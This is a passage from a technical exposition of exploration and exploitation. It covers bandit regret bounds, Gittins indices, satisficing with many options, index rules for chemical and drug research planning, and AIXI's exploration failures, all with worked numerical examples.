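For payoffs between 0 and 1, a simple version of the bound in period t, for an arm that the agent has played s times, is

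average payoff so far + √(ln t / s).

Suppose that after 1,000 periods, arm A has succeeded in 60% of 900 plays and arm B in 50% of 100 plays. Their bounds are 0.688 and 0.763, so the agent plays B. If A had instead succeeded in 60% of 800 plays and B in 50% of 200, the bounds would be 0.693 and 0.686, and the agent would play A. It would eventually return to B, because the ln t term slowly raises B's bound while A's bound falls towards 0.6. If A kept succeeding in 60% of its plays, B's bound would be higher after about 120 more periods.

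An agent using upper confidence bounds avoids incomplete learning because a neglected arm's bound eventually rises above any fixed payoff, whereas the arm's Gittins index would stay the same.

In the long run, this agent plays B about 100 ln T times, roughly twice the Lai–Robbins minimum. A narrower bound comes closer to the minimum. A version called KL-UCB, which measures plausibility with the same divergence as the theorem, reaches it for success-or-failure arms. Thompson's rule also achieves logarithmic regret, although researchers proved this only in 2012, nearly eighty years after he proposed the rule.

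To keep regret low, the agent must explore less and less often but never stop. If it plays B about 49 ln T times over T periods, it plays B about once every 200 periods around period 10,000 and once every 20,000 periods around period one million. A common shortcut is to choose a random arm with a fixed probability. With a probability of 10% and two arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the agent plays the worse arm at least 5% of the time and loses at least 5,000 expected successes over a million plays, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 68. If the probability of a random choice falls in proportion to 1/t, regret becomes logarithmic again. But the agent then has to know roughly how far apart the two best arms are, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that performance deteriorates quickly if it gets this wrong.

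These figures are all averages, and unlucky runs can be much worse. With upper confidence bounds, the probability of a loss proportional to T falls only as a power of T, not exponentially.

### Why a fixed discount factor gives high regret

Gittins's rule is optimal for a discounting agent but does poorly when judged by regret. The chemist with a flat prior and γ = 0.9 drops a catalyst with an 80% success rate about 28% of the time, and then loses 0.2 of a batch every week. Her average regret is therefore about 560 batches over 10,000 weeks and 5,600 over 100,000. With γ = 0.99 the regret is about a quarter as large, but it still grows in proportion to time. Gutin and Farias proved that some two-armed problems produce linear regret at every fixed γ below 1.

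The remedy in "Optimistic Gittins Indices" (Gutin and Farias, 2016) is to raise γ over time, roughly as 1 − 1/t. The agent's effective horizon then equals the number of periods that have passed, so it always plans as if it were about halfway through the problem. One version sets the effective horizon to the next power of two, which is 1,024 at period 1,000. Its regret over T periods, averaged over the prior, grows at most as (ln T)³, while the best possible is of order (ln T)². Gutin and Farias suspect that the gap comes from their proof, not the rule. They also proved that the one-trial optimistic index with γ = 1 − 1/t and a flat prior meets the Lai–Robbins bound exactly in the long run.

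### The index as a quantile

Gittins indices and upper confidence bounds come from different traditions, but for a very patient agent they are nearly the same number. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proved this for arms with normally distributed payoffs. If the posterior for the arm's average payoff has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then as γ approaches 1,

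index = μ + σ × z(γ) + an error that shrinks to zero,

where z(γ) is the γ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1−γ. The index is therefore close to the payoff that the arm's true average exceeds with a probability of one in N, where N is the effective horizon. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 periods values an arm at about the level that only one such arm in 1,000 would surpass.

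Russo explains the result using the imaginary charge for each play. A very patient agent could test the arm for a long time and keep playing only if its average payoff exceeded the charge. The agent gains so much from playing a good arm for the rest of a long horizon that any losses during testing hardly matter, so a charge is fair only if the arm's average is very unlikely to exceed it. His proof places the index between two simpler calculations. The upper limit is the one-trial optimistic index, and the lower limit comes from an agent that tests the arm for a fixed number of periods and then decides for good. If σ is 1 and single payoffs also have a standard deviation of 1, the test lasts (ln N)² periods, which is 48 out of 1,000 or 191 out of a million.

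The table gives the exploration premium in units of σ. The last column is an upper bound on the exact premium and is calculated from the one-trial optimistic index.

| γ | Effective horizon | Premium by the quantile formula | Ceiling on the exact premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.33 | 1.72 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3.09 | 2.44 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 4.12 |

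The premium grows slowly with patience. Lengthening the horizon from 100 periods to 1,000 raises the quantile by only a third, while doubling the uncertainty about the arm doubles the premium. For two very patient agents, differences in what they know about an arm usually matter much more than differences in patience.

The formula's error also shrinks slowly. Even at an effective horizon of a million periods, the quantile is more than half a standard deviation above the ceiling. The formula describes how the index behaves in the limit, but it is not an accurate way to calculate the index.

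The quantile formula is least accurate when payoffs are noisy, because it depends on how uncertain the agent is but not on how quickly the agent can learn. Russo warns that upper confidence bounds can lead to wasteful exploration when the noise is large relative to the time horizon. Suppose an arm's average payoff has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but single payoffs have a standard deviation of 10. Ten plays would reduce the agent's uncertainty by only 5%. At γ = 0.9 the quantile formula gives a premium of 1.28, while the exact premium is below 0.3. The optimal agent would therefore never choose this arm over a known option that pays 1.2. If the arm's payoffs averaged 0, an agent using the quantile would play it 15 times before giving up, which is longer than its effective horizon.

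Fu Chang and Tze Leung Lai first found the connection between indices and upper confidence bounds in 1987, in a difficult paper that few researchers read. Russo counted a single citation of it in 2018, compared with more than 200 for the 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins.

### Exploring with a known end date

Some agents care equally about every period up to a fixed end. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied an index for them. It is the fair charge for an arm when the agent does not discount and has only m plays left. For normal payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, he proved that the premium is at most

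σ × √(2 ln(m / (ln m)^1.5)),

and that this is close to the true premium when m is large. The premium is therefore at most 3.4σ with 10,000 plays left and 2.2σ with 100 left, and with one play left it is zero. A standard upper confidence bound does the opposite, since the bound of an arm the agent isn't playing keeps rising until the end, when information about it has become useless.

Lattimore proved that with a flat prior this index rule has regret of the same order as upper confidence bound rules do on any given problem. His upper bound on its worst-case regret is larger than the best possible by a factor of √(ln T). In his experiments, the rule was never much worse than the best competing rules and often much better.

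The index rule is not exactly optimal, because Gittins's theorem does not hold with a deadline. Lattimore gives an example with two plays left, in which arm 1 has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and arm 2 has prior variance 1/2. The index rule starts with arm 2 if its prior mean is above 0.082, but the best plan does so only above 0.116. If that mean is 0.1, the index rule earns 0.318 on average and the best plan 0.335. In simulations with two arms and short horizons, he could hardly distinguish the index rule from the best plan.

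A bad prior does more damage. He showed that the rule's regret eventually becomes logarithmic under any normal prior that leaves some uncertainty about every arm. But if the prior favours one arm and another is better, the agent can incur large regret before then. The prior also affects which data the agent collects, so new data may not correct it as quickly as they would in ordinary prediction.

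Lattimore's index requires a known end date, and he notes that the natural extension is to put a prior on an unknown one. If the problem has the same chance of ending in every period, the result is geometric discounting, which is easy to calculate with but makes regret grow in proportion to time. He considers a power law more natural, under which a problem that has already lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. For instance, if the chance of reaching period t falls as 1/t, the chance of ending in period t, once it is reached, is about 1/t, which matches Gutin and Farias's rising discount factor of 1 − 1/t. The optimal plan is then much harder to calculate, because it must also account for the risk of ending continuing to fall.

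### More options than anyone can try

The worst-case regret √(KT) grows with the number of arms. When there are as many arms as plays, it equals T, so it no longer limits the agent's losses. Many real choices have at least as many arms as plays. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) gives the example of a biologist looking for a biomarker, a single measurable feature that indicates a disease, among far more candidates than she can test.

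Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, studied a case in which each arm pays a fixed amount, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one play reveals that amount exactly. With K arms, the chance of finding the best one within t plays is at most t/K. But an agent needs only 1/ε plays on average to find an arm within ε of the highest possible payoff, no matter how many arms there are.

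Thompson's rule, which plays arms according to their chance of being the best, does badly here. With unlimited arms there is always a better one left to find, so the rule never plays any arm twice and earns an average of 0.5 per period forever. Russo and Van Roy propose to satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Their agent stops at the first arm that pays at least 1 − ε. The search takes about 1/ε plays and loses about half a unit on each, while settling loses about ε/2 in every later period. With an effective horizon of N, the total loss is smallest when ε is about 1/√N, and it is then at most √N.

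The Gittins index leads to the same behaviour. The index of an untried arm in this problem is 1/(1 + √(1−γ)), so a discounting agent should keep trying new arms until one yields more than this value, and then stay with it. On average it tries 1 + √N arms. The table compares the discounted regret of this optimal rule with that of Thompson's rule.

| γ | Payoff at which to settle | Average number of arms tried | Regret of the optimal rule | Regret of Thompson's rule |
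|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 4 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 11 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 33 | 31 | 500 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 101 | 99 | 5,000 |

An agent with a horizon 100 times longer tries only about ten times as many options. It also never finds the best option, but no agent can in this problem.

When payoffs are noisy, the agent may also have to test each arm many times. Russo and Van Roy proved that the regret of their satisficing version of Thompson's rule, measured against an arm that is just good enough, is at most of order √(N/δ) up to logarithmic factors, where δ is the share of arms that are good enough. In the worst case, no rule can do much better. This expression is √(KT) with N in place of T and 1/δ in place of K. If one arm in 100 is good enough, the regret from searching infinitely many arms for a good enough one is therefore about the same as the regret from searching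 100 arms for the best.

The share of good arms matters in the same way in other work. *Bandits with many optimal arms* (2021) describes a rule that draws a random sample of arms and then uses upper confidence bounds on the sample alone. The paper gives a regret that depends on the proportion of optimal arms, not on the total number of arms. If 10% are optimal, a random sample of 132 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing none of them. *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (2018) gives a formula for the number of plays needed to find an arm within ε of the best. If arm qualities are spread evenly, that number is of order 1/ε², or a few hundred plays for ε = 0.1, compared with ten plays when there is no noise.

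*Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) emphasises that the most important factor is how quickly arms become rare as their payoffs approach the best. Suppose that payoffs are free of noise and the share of arms within ε of the best is ε^β. The same balance between searching and settling then gives a regret of order N^(β/(1+β)). With an effective horizon N of 10,000 periods, this is about 22 for β = 1/2, 100 for β = 1 and 460 for β = 2.

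Many of these rules require the agent to know something about how arm qualities are distributed, which an agent facing unfamiliar options often does not know. If an agent with γ = 0.99 believes that payoffs go up to 1 when they stop at 0.9, it will wait for an arm that pays 0.91 and never settle. It will earn 0.45 per period, half of what the best arms would pay. Setting the threshold too low is a much smaller mistake, because the agent still ends up with a reasonably good arm. If payoffs do go up to 1, an agent with the same γ that settles at 0.8 instead of 0.91 has a regret of about 12 instead of 9.

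Options often share features that an agent can use to narrow its search. Russo and Van Roy simulated a website choosing among 400 advertisements with two known features. Each advertisement's revenue depended partly on its features and partly on its unpredictable appeal. Over the first 50 periods, an agent that learned which features were valuable and settled for a good enough advertisement earned an average of 1.21 per period. An agent that settled but ignored the features earned 0.79, and Thompson's rule, which used the features but did not settle, earned 0.67.

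## Research projects: search costs, delays and new discoveries

In the standard bandit problem, an arm yields a reward each time the agent plays it. A research project, by contrast, usually takes money and time at the start and pays later, if at all. Its sponsor can often stop it partway through, and its results may create new projects. Gittins had such projects in mind from the beginning, and the index can handle each of these features under certain conditions.

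### Gittins's chemists

In *Optimal resource allocation in chemical research*, Gittins (1969) studied how to divide scientific effort among competing projects, but could determine the best policy for only two. In *Some problems of stochastic resource allocation*, Gittins (1972) studied jobs of uncertain length and applied the results to chemical research. Completing one job at a time minimizes the total delay if a job becomes more likely to finish the longer people have worked on it, but working on several at once is better if it becomes less likely.

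The expected length of a project is a poor guide to its priority. Suppose project X takes one month with probability 1/2 and 19 months otherwise, so it takes ten months on average, while project Y always takes six. Scully and Terenin's version of the index for such jobs ranks each job by its lowest achievable ratio of expected time spent to chance of completion, and the job with the lowest ratio goes first. One month on X has an even chance of finishing it, so its ratio is two months per completion, compared with six for Y. The chemist should therefore give X one month and switch to Y if X is still unfinished. The average completion time of the two projects is then ten months, compared with 11 if she completes Y first and 13 if she completes X first.

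Gittins (1974), in *Resource allocation in speculative chemical research*, used a probabilistic theory to suggest a balance between long-term and short-term projects. Glazebrook (1976), in *A profitability index for alternative research projects*, considered a company that needs only one of several projects to succeed and wants to spend as little as possible before that happens. The best strategy follows from an index for each project. When every project is a single attempt, the index is the chance of success divided by the cost. If one attempt costs 4 and succeeds half the time, and another costs 1 and succeeds one time in five, their indices are 0.125 and 0.2, so the second should go first. That order costs 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 on average, compared with 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 for the reverse. In 1981 Gittins and D. M. Roberts published RESPRO, an interactive procedure for planning research on new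 chemical products.

In Gittins's model of drug research, an arm is a family of related compounds, and playing it means testing one more compound from the family. Wang and Gittins (1991), in *A Note on Gittins Indices for Pharmaceutical Research*, assume that some compounds in a family have no detectable activity and that the activity of the rest follows an exponential distribution, in which high values are rarer than low ones. The chemist knows neither the share of active compounds nor their average activity. She wants to find, in as few tests as possible, a compound whose activity exceeds a target. A family's index is the highest ratio, over all stopping rules, of the chance of reaching the target to the expected number of tests. Under the index rule, she always tests a compound from the family with the highest index.

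This rule can favour a family that looks worse on average. Suppose the target is 10 and the chemist has the following information on two families, which already includes her prior.

| Family | Inactive compounds | Active compounds | Total activity | Expected activity of the next compound | Chance that the next compound exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 2.8% |
| B | 2 | 8 | 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |

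Most compounds in family A do nothing, but the few active ones may be strong. The chemist also has more to learn about A, because she has only two active compounds from which to estimate how strong the others might be. A company that wants one excellent drug should judge each family by the upper end of its range, not its average.

The exact index in this model depends on all four numbers in a family's record, so it is laborious to compute. Wang and Gittins proved a convenient lower bound: a family's index is at least the estimated share of active compounds multiplied by the index the family would have if it had no inactive compounds. For family A the share is 2/10. An earlier version of the bound used 1/9 instead, so the new bound is almost twice as high.

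### How much better a delayed payoff must be

The drug model counts tests and ignores time. To see what time does, suppose the chemist's present method pays 1 per period. She can stop using it for L periods to do research, during which she earns nothing. With probability p the research produces a new method that pays h per period forever, and otherwise she goes back to the old one. Doing the research is worth

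γ^L × (ph + 1 − p)/(1−γ),

and staying with the old method is worth 1/(1−γ). The two are equal when

h = (1 − γ^L(1−p)) / (γ^L p) = 1 + (γ^(−L) − 1)/p.

For L = 1 this gives the one-trial index, except that the first success arrives a period later. The table shows how many times better the new method must be than the old one.

| Length L | Chance of success p | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
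| 1 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.002 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.74 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 19.7 | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 188 | 11.6 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 376,000 | 18.3 | 2.05 |

An agent with an effective horizon of ten periods would turn down a ten-period project with a one-in-ten chance of making its method 19 times as good. With a horizon of 1,000 periods, the agent would accept a project of the same length and chance of success even if success improved the method by only a little over 10%.

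When the project is much shorter than the effective horizon N, the required improvement h − 1 is close to L/(pN), which explains most of the table. An agent that kept starting such projects would spend an average of L/p periods on research for each success, so the gain from a success over a horizon of N has to make up for what the agent gave up in those periods. For L = 10, p = 0.1 and N = 1,000, this gives 100/1,000 = 0.10, as in the table. In this range, doubling a project's length raises the required improvement by about as much as halving its chance of success. For an impatient agent, doubling the length raises it by much more. At γ = 0.9, a ten-period project with an even chance of success requires h = 4.74, while a one-period project with a one-in-twenty chance requires only 3.22, although both need an average of 20 periods of research per success.

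Singla (2022), in *Gittins' Index Theorem*, considers a company that makes a profit of 10 a year. If it spends all its profit on development for five years, it has a 50% chance of then raising it to 11 a year. By the formula, the company should invest only if γ is above 0.990 per year, an effective horizon of about 103 years. With γ = 0.95, the new profit would have to be at least 15.8 a year.

These thresholds are high partly because the company gives up all its income during the research. If research takes only a share s of that income, the required improvement shrinks in proportion, to s(γ^(−L) − 1)/p. At γ = 0.99, a ten-period project with a one-in-ten chance of success must improve the method by about 106% if it takes all of current income, but by only about 11% if it takes a tenth.

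The formula also assumes that the improvement lasts forever. If a patent expires or a better method appears after M periods, and the agent's payoff then returns to 1, the required improvement must be divided by 1 − γ^M. With M = 20, the ten-period project with a one-in-ten chance requires a method 22 times as good at γ = 0.9, 6.8 times as good at γ = 0.99 and 6.1 times as good at γ = 0.999. This multiple stays above 6 however patient the agent is, because each success takes 100 periods of research on average and yields only 20 periods of benefit, whereas it would approach 1 if the improvement were permanent.

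### Choosing one result from many

Sometimes an agent will use only one of the results it finds, as when a company tests several processes but builds one plant. This is the closed-box problem described earlier, which Martin Weitzman solved in 1979 under the name Pandora's box. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market*, presents it as a choice among occupations or college majors, each of which a person has to try before finding out how well it suits them.

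The agent opens boxes in descending order of their index G, which solves E[max(v − G, 0)] = c for a box with cost c and reward v. It stops when it has found a reward at least as high as the G of every box still closed.

In Scully and Terenin's example, where each box costs 1 to open, the agent should open box B (18 with probability 1/5) before box A (14 with probability 1/2), although A has a much higher average. The order affects the reward only if both boxes are full, which happens with probability 1/10. An agent that opened A first would then stop at 14, because 14 is more than B's index of 13, while an agent that opened B first would get 18. Opening B first therefore adds 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to the expected reward. It also raises the expected number of boxes opened from 1.5 to 1.8, because B is empty four times out of five, and this adds 0.3 to the expected cost. The net gain from opening B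 first is 0.1 on average.

For a box that contains v with probability q and is otherwise empty, the equation gives

G = v − c/q = (qv − c)/q.

The numerator is the box's expected reward minus its cost. It is 6 for box A and only 2.6 for box B, but dividing by the chances of success, 1/2 and 1/5, puts B ahead. Of two boxes with the same positive expected net reward, the agent should first open the one less likely to contain a reward. If it is empty, the agent has lost only c and can open the other. Looking only one step ahead misses this advantage, and Scully and Terenin note that the loss from doing so can be arbitrarily large in other examples.

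Delay weakens the case for long shots. In Heckman's treatment of job search, a person pays now and sees the offer one period later. Applying the same reasoning to a box whose contents arrive after L periods gives

G = (γ^L qv − c) / (1 − γ^L(1−q)),

which, for c = 0, is the delay formula from the research problem turned upside down. Take a long shot worth 100 with a probability of 0.2 and a safer project worth 60 with a probability of 0.8, each costing 5. Without discounting their indices are 75 and 53.75. If both take two periods and γ = 0.9, the indices are 31.8 and 40.4, and the safer project should go first. A failed project now delays everything that comes after it, and the long shot fails four times as often.

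An agent may be able to keep several results, as when a company has room for three new products. Scully and Terenin show that, without discounting, the same index rule is still optimal when the agent continues until it has selected k boxes.

### Projects in stages

The chemist who gave up her income for ten periods learned nothing until the end. In most projects, researchers learn something earlier. Suppose her project still takes up to ten periods and has a one-in-ten chance of success, but is split into two steps. A feasibility test takes two periods and passes with probability 0.2. If it passes, development takes eight more periods and succeeds half the time. If either step fails, she returns to her old method immediately.

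| Plan | Expected periods of research | Required factor at γ = 0.9 | At γ = 0.99 | At γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only at the end | 10 | 19.7 | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Development, then test | 9 | 18.5 | 1.96 | 1.09 |
| Test, then development | 3.6 | 9.1 | 1.39 | 1.04 |

Being able to stop early makes little difference if the long step comes first. If the short step that usually fails comes first, the chemist needs only about a third as much improvement at γ = 0.99, because she drops four projects in five after two periods.

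The table also shows why a sponsor might rightly continue a project that it would not start today. At γ = 0.99, the new method must be 39% better to justify starting. Once the project has passed the test, an improvement of 17% is enough to justify the remaining eight periods. The second figure is lower because less work remains and the chance of success has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, not because of the time already spent.

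Scully and Terenin extend the box problem in the same way. The first inspection reveals a label and the second opens the box. The agent finds the index by working backwards from the value of the open box to the index for each label, and then to the index of the untouched box. Suppose box B's cost of 1 is split into 0.2 for reading the label and 0.8 for opening the box. The label is promising with probability 0.4. A box with a promising label contains 18 half the time and is otherwise empty, and a box with any other label is always empty. The untouched box then has an index of 15.4, compared with 13 when the agent had to pay the full cost before learning anything. A promising label raises the index to 16.4.

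In 1981 Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman modelled exploratory projects in which the sponsor pays in instalments, learns about the benefit along the way, collects it only on completion and may stop at any point. A sponsor who simply compares total expected benefit with total expected cost may reject such a project even when it is worth starting. Suppose an initial study costs 1 and reveals whether the benefit will be 16 or 0, which are equally likely, and completing the project costs a further 9. Committing to both stages at the outset loses 2 on average. Paying for the study and completing the project only if the benefit is 16 gains ½ × (16 − 9) − 1 = 2.5 on average.

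The gain depends on how widely the possible benefits are spread. If the benefit were equally likely to be 10 or 6, its average would still be 8, but the study would lose 0.5. In general, the study is worth doing if E[max(benefit − cost of completion, 0)] exceeds its cost. This is the box equation with the cost of completion in place of G.

### Drug development

Drug development is an example of research with long and uncertain stages. *Models and Software for Improving the Profitability of Pharmaceutical Research* (Qu, 2011), a thesis that Gittins supervised, reports industry estimates of 10 to 15 years and £500 million to £1.2 billion for bringing one drug to market. Of every 5,000 compounds that companies identify as possible drugs, about five are considered safe enough for human trials, and one reaches the market.

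The trials have three phases. In the figures Qu cites for the mid-2000s, about 65% of drugs passed phase I, 33% phase II and 60% phase III, so about one drug in eight passed all three. Phase I takes six to nine months, phase II one to two years and phase III two to four years. At the midpoint of each range, all three phases take about 61 months, but if a company stops at the first failure, its trials take an average of only 27 months per drug. It therefore needs about 17 years of trials per success, compared with about 40 if it learned the results only at the end.

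Before the trials, a company looks for a lead compound, which shows the desired activity, and then makes variations on it, called a lead series. The best variation becomes a candidate drug. Gittins and his co-workers at Oxford developed models to help companies decide how many scientists to assign to each stage and how many candidates to take from each series. They judge a project by its profitability index, the ratio of its expected net present value to its expected cost. Like the Gittins index, this is a ratio of reward to the resource used, but the resource is money instead of discounted time.

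In Gittins's models from the 1990s, larger teams than were then typical often made early-stage research considerably more profitable. One reason, from the delay formula, is that a team twice the size that finishes in half the time uses the same number of person-years and gets the result sooner. In practice, doubling a team rarely halves the time, so the best size depends on how quickly the benefit of adding people declines.

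Yu and Gittins (2007) found that developing a second lead series is often worth the extra cost, because drugs from the same series can all fail for similar reasons. Suppose half of all series have a hidden flaw that makes every candidate fail, and candidates from a sound series succeed 40% of the time. The first candidate from any series then has a 20% chance of success. If it fails, the probability of a flaw rises to 62.5%, and the next candidate from the same series has a 15% chance, compared with 20% for one from a new series. The series behaves like an arm whose index falls after a failure. But moving to a new series can take another 18 to 30 months of work on its compounds, so a small drop in the old series' chances may not justify the move.

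*Optimal Selection Policies for a Sequence of Candidate Drugs* (Charalambous and Gittins, 2008) gave explicit optimal policies for two restricted versions of Yu and Gittins's model. Qu studied a simple rule called forwards induction, which always takes the step with the highest expected rate of reward and does not look further ahead. Qu proved that the rule is optimal when all candidates come from a single series, and found that it is usually close to optimal in other cases. One of Qu's versions updates the chances of success as a project's results come in.

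*Scientific Manpower Allocation to New Drug Screening Programs* describes a model that uses standard dynamic programming, rather than an index, to assign scientists jointly to all competing programmes. The model can account for differences in the size, timing and cost of the products, but it requires more calculation than an index would.

Research planning also has features that Gittins's original framework leaves out. *Gittins-index heuristics for research planning* (1995) lists four: some tasks must wait for others, the result of one task can affect another, sponsors have options to stop or invest, and a project may succeed by a route that skips some tasks. Having to wait for other tasks is harmless if the tasks form a single chain, as in the chemist's two-step project, because the whole chain can count as one arm. It is harder to handle when a task needs results from several chains.

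There is little evidence on how closely real laboratories follow any of these rules. Zhuo (2025), in *Exploitation vs. Exploration in Research Labs*, attributes this to a lack of detailed enough data and to the difficulty of modelling decisions with so many possible actions.

### Discoveries that create new options

A successful project often raises questions that nobody could have worked on before. In a branching bandit, playing an arm can produce new arms, whose number and type may be random. Whittle extended the index theorem in 1981 to an agent that keeps acquiring new arms, and Gideon Weiss studied branching bandits in 1988. Scully and Terenin include branching bandits among the problems for which an index rule remains optimal.

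If a project can produce new projects, its index has to account for them. The index is still the highest ratio of expected discounted payoff to expected discounted time, but the agent can spend some of that time on the new projects. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and a basic research project lasts one period and pays nothing itself. With probability 0.3 it opens two follow-up projects, each of which takes one period and pays 4 once. The expected payoff is 0.3 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4) = 2.05, the expected time is 1 + 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 1.51, and the index is 1.36.

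| Follow-up projects after a success | Index of the basic project |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 2.55 |
| unlimited | 2.92 |

An agent whose ordinary work pays 1 per period should start the basic project if a success would open two follow-ups, but not if it would open only one. The index levels off as the number of follow-ups grows because the agent can work on only one at a time and discounts the later ones. A field with unlimited follow-ups is worth exactly as much as a new method that pays 4 per period forever, and the delay formula with L = 1 gives the same index of 2.92.

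A project's index rises because of the new projects it opens only if they are better than it is. If a project yields 1 per period and opens ten more that also yield 1 per period, its index is still 1. The agent will be busy for longer but gets no more reward in any period, so it has no reason to start this project before another that yields 1 per period and opens nothing.

This version of the index works because follow-up projects in a branching bandit do not exist until their parent succeeds, so the parent's index can include all of their value. The ordinary index failed in the example of a test that informs about an existing method because the method was available with or without the test, so its value belonged to a separate arm.

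The calculation also fails if a discovery needs more than one parent project. Suppose a method that yields 4 per period forever requires the results of two projects, each of which takes one period, always succeeds and yields nothing itself. Neither project opens anything alone, so each has an index of 0, and an agent who follows the indices and whose ordinary work yields 1 per period would never start either. Treated as a single two-period project, they have an index of 0.81 × 4 = 3.24.

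New options can also arrive from outside, for instance when another laboratory publishes a result. Scully and Terenin note that index rules are not optimal if new options can arrive in an arbitrary pattern. A researcher who knows that a far better project will become available in two weeks should choose work that fits into that time, much as she would if her contract ended then. In the queueing problems Scully and Terenin describe, the rule remains optimal if arrivals are memoryless, meaning that the chance of a new one is the same at every moment, whatever has happened before.

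## Agents that must learn a whole environment

The Gittins index works only if choosing one option leaves the others as they were. A chemist who wrecks the reactor while testing a new catalyst can no longer use the old catalyst, and one who learns a new technique can run experiments she couldn't run before. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, covers such cases. In each period the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after every possible history of actions, observations and rewards.

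In a bandit problem, the agent only has to learn how good each arm is. In a general environment it also has to learn where each action leads, perhaps many periods later, and it may not be able to go back and try again.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal agent for this problem, AIXI, in 2000. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it maximises expected discounted reward given its own prior. The prior covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another starts with about a millionth of the other's probability. After every period, AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and then takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected discounted reward.

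The chemist with a flat prior on a success rate does a small version of the same calculation. AIXI would also consider the possibility that the catalyst works only in winter, or only after forty failed trials. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and researchers use it to study what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

The value of a plan is usually stated as (1−γ) times its expected total discounted reward, which makes it a reward per period. A plan worth 0.6 is as good as a known option that gives a reward of 0.6 every period forever.

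### Two standards for learning to act well

Regret is too strict a measure for general environments. Suppose an agent must walk through one of two doors and cannot come back. Behind one door it earns 1 in every period, behind the other it earns nothing, and it does not know which is which. Whatever rule it follows, the doors can be arranged so that it picks the bad one with probability at least 1/2, so its expected regret over T periods is at least T/2.

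Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, instead measured the gap in value between the agent and the best plan available from its current position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if this gap shrinks to zero in every one of them, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all periods so far shrinks to zero in every one. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, provided that they take up a shrinking share of its time.

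Suppose two catalysts work 50% and 60% of the time, and γ = 0.9.

- A chemist who has permanently dropped the better one has a gap of 0.1 forever and meets neither standard.
- A chemist who uses upper confidence bounds returns to the worse one at ever longer intervals, so she meets the weak standard. In each week when she returns, however, the gap is at least (1−γ) × 0.1 = 0.01, so she fails the strong one.
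- A chemist who picks a catalyst at random with probability 1/t in week t, and otherwise uses the one with the better record, meets both. Her chance of a wasted week goes to zero, but the expected number of random weeks grows as ln t and has no limit.

### Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In 2010 Laurent Orseau disproved this and showed that no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior over these environments can be weakly asymptotically optimal in all of them.

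Leike gives a short version of the proof. In one environment, action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B starts a run of zero rewards so long that it covers nearly all of the agent's discounted future. Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent took B infinitely often. Because it learns to predict the results of its own plan, it would eventually expect almost no reward when it took B. But the probability it assigns to this environment never falls below the prior w, so it could expect at least w × 0.5 by staying with A. It therefore takes B only finitely often. A second environment is identical until the agent has stopped taking B, after which B gives a reward of 1 in every period. The agent never discovers this, so its gap from the optimal value stays at 0.5 forever. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

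Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example small enough to calculate. An agent with γ = 0.9 has a known option that gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives no reward until some unknown week, and a reward of 1 in every week from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this switch never coming and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to its coming in week i, which is 1/4 for week 0, 1/12 for week 1 and 1/24 for week 2.

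Trying the second action once in week 0 and keeping it only if it works is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore. Suppose it also tries in week 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the switch will ever come is now 1/103. Even if the next try were certain to catch any switch, it would be worth only 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455, so the agent never tries again.

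Dynamic programming gives the best plan, which Cohen and colleagues did not work out. The agent first tries in week 1, when the chance that the switch has already come is 1/3, up from 1/4 in week 0. If that fails, it tries again in week 7 and for the last time in week 106. If the switch comes later than that, the agent forever earns half of what it could have. Before starting, it gave this a probability of only 0.46%.

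A more patient agent explores for longer but still eventually stops. In this example, an agent with an effective horizon of N weeks gives up exploring the first time it fails in week N−2 or later, where N−2 is 98 at γ = 0.99. Incomplete learning in bandits comes from early bad luck, but the payoffs here involve no luck, and the agent goes wrong because the environment changes after it has stopped exploring.

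### Priors that forbid exploring

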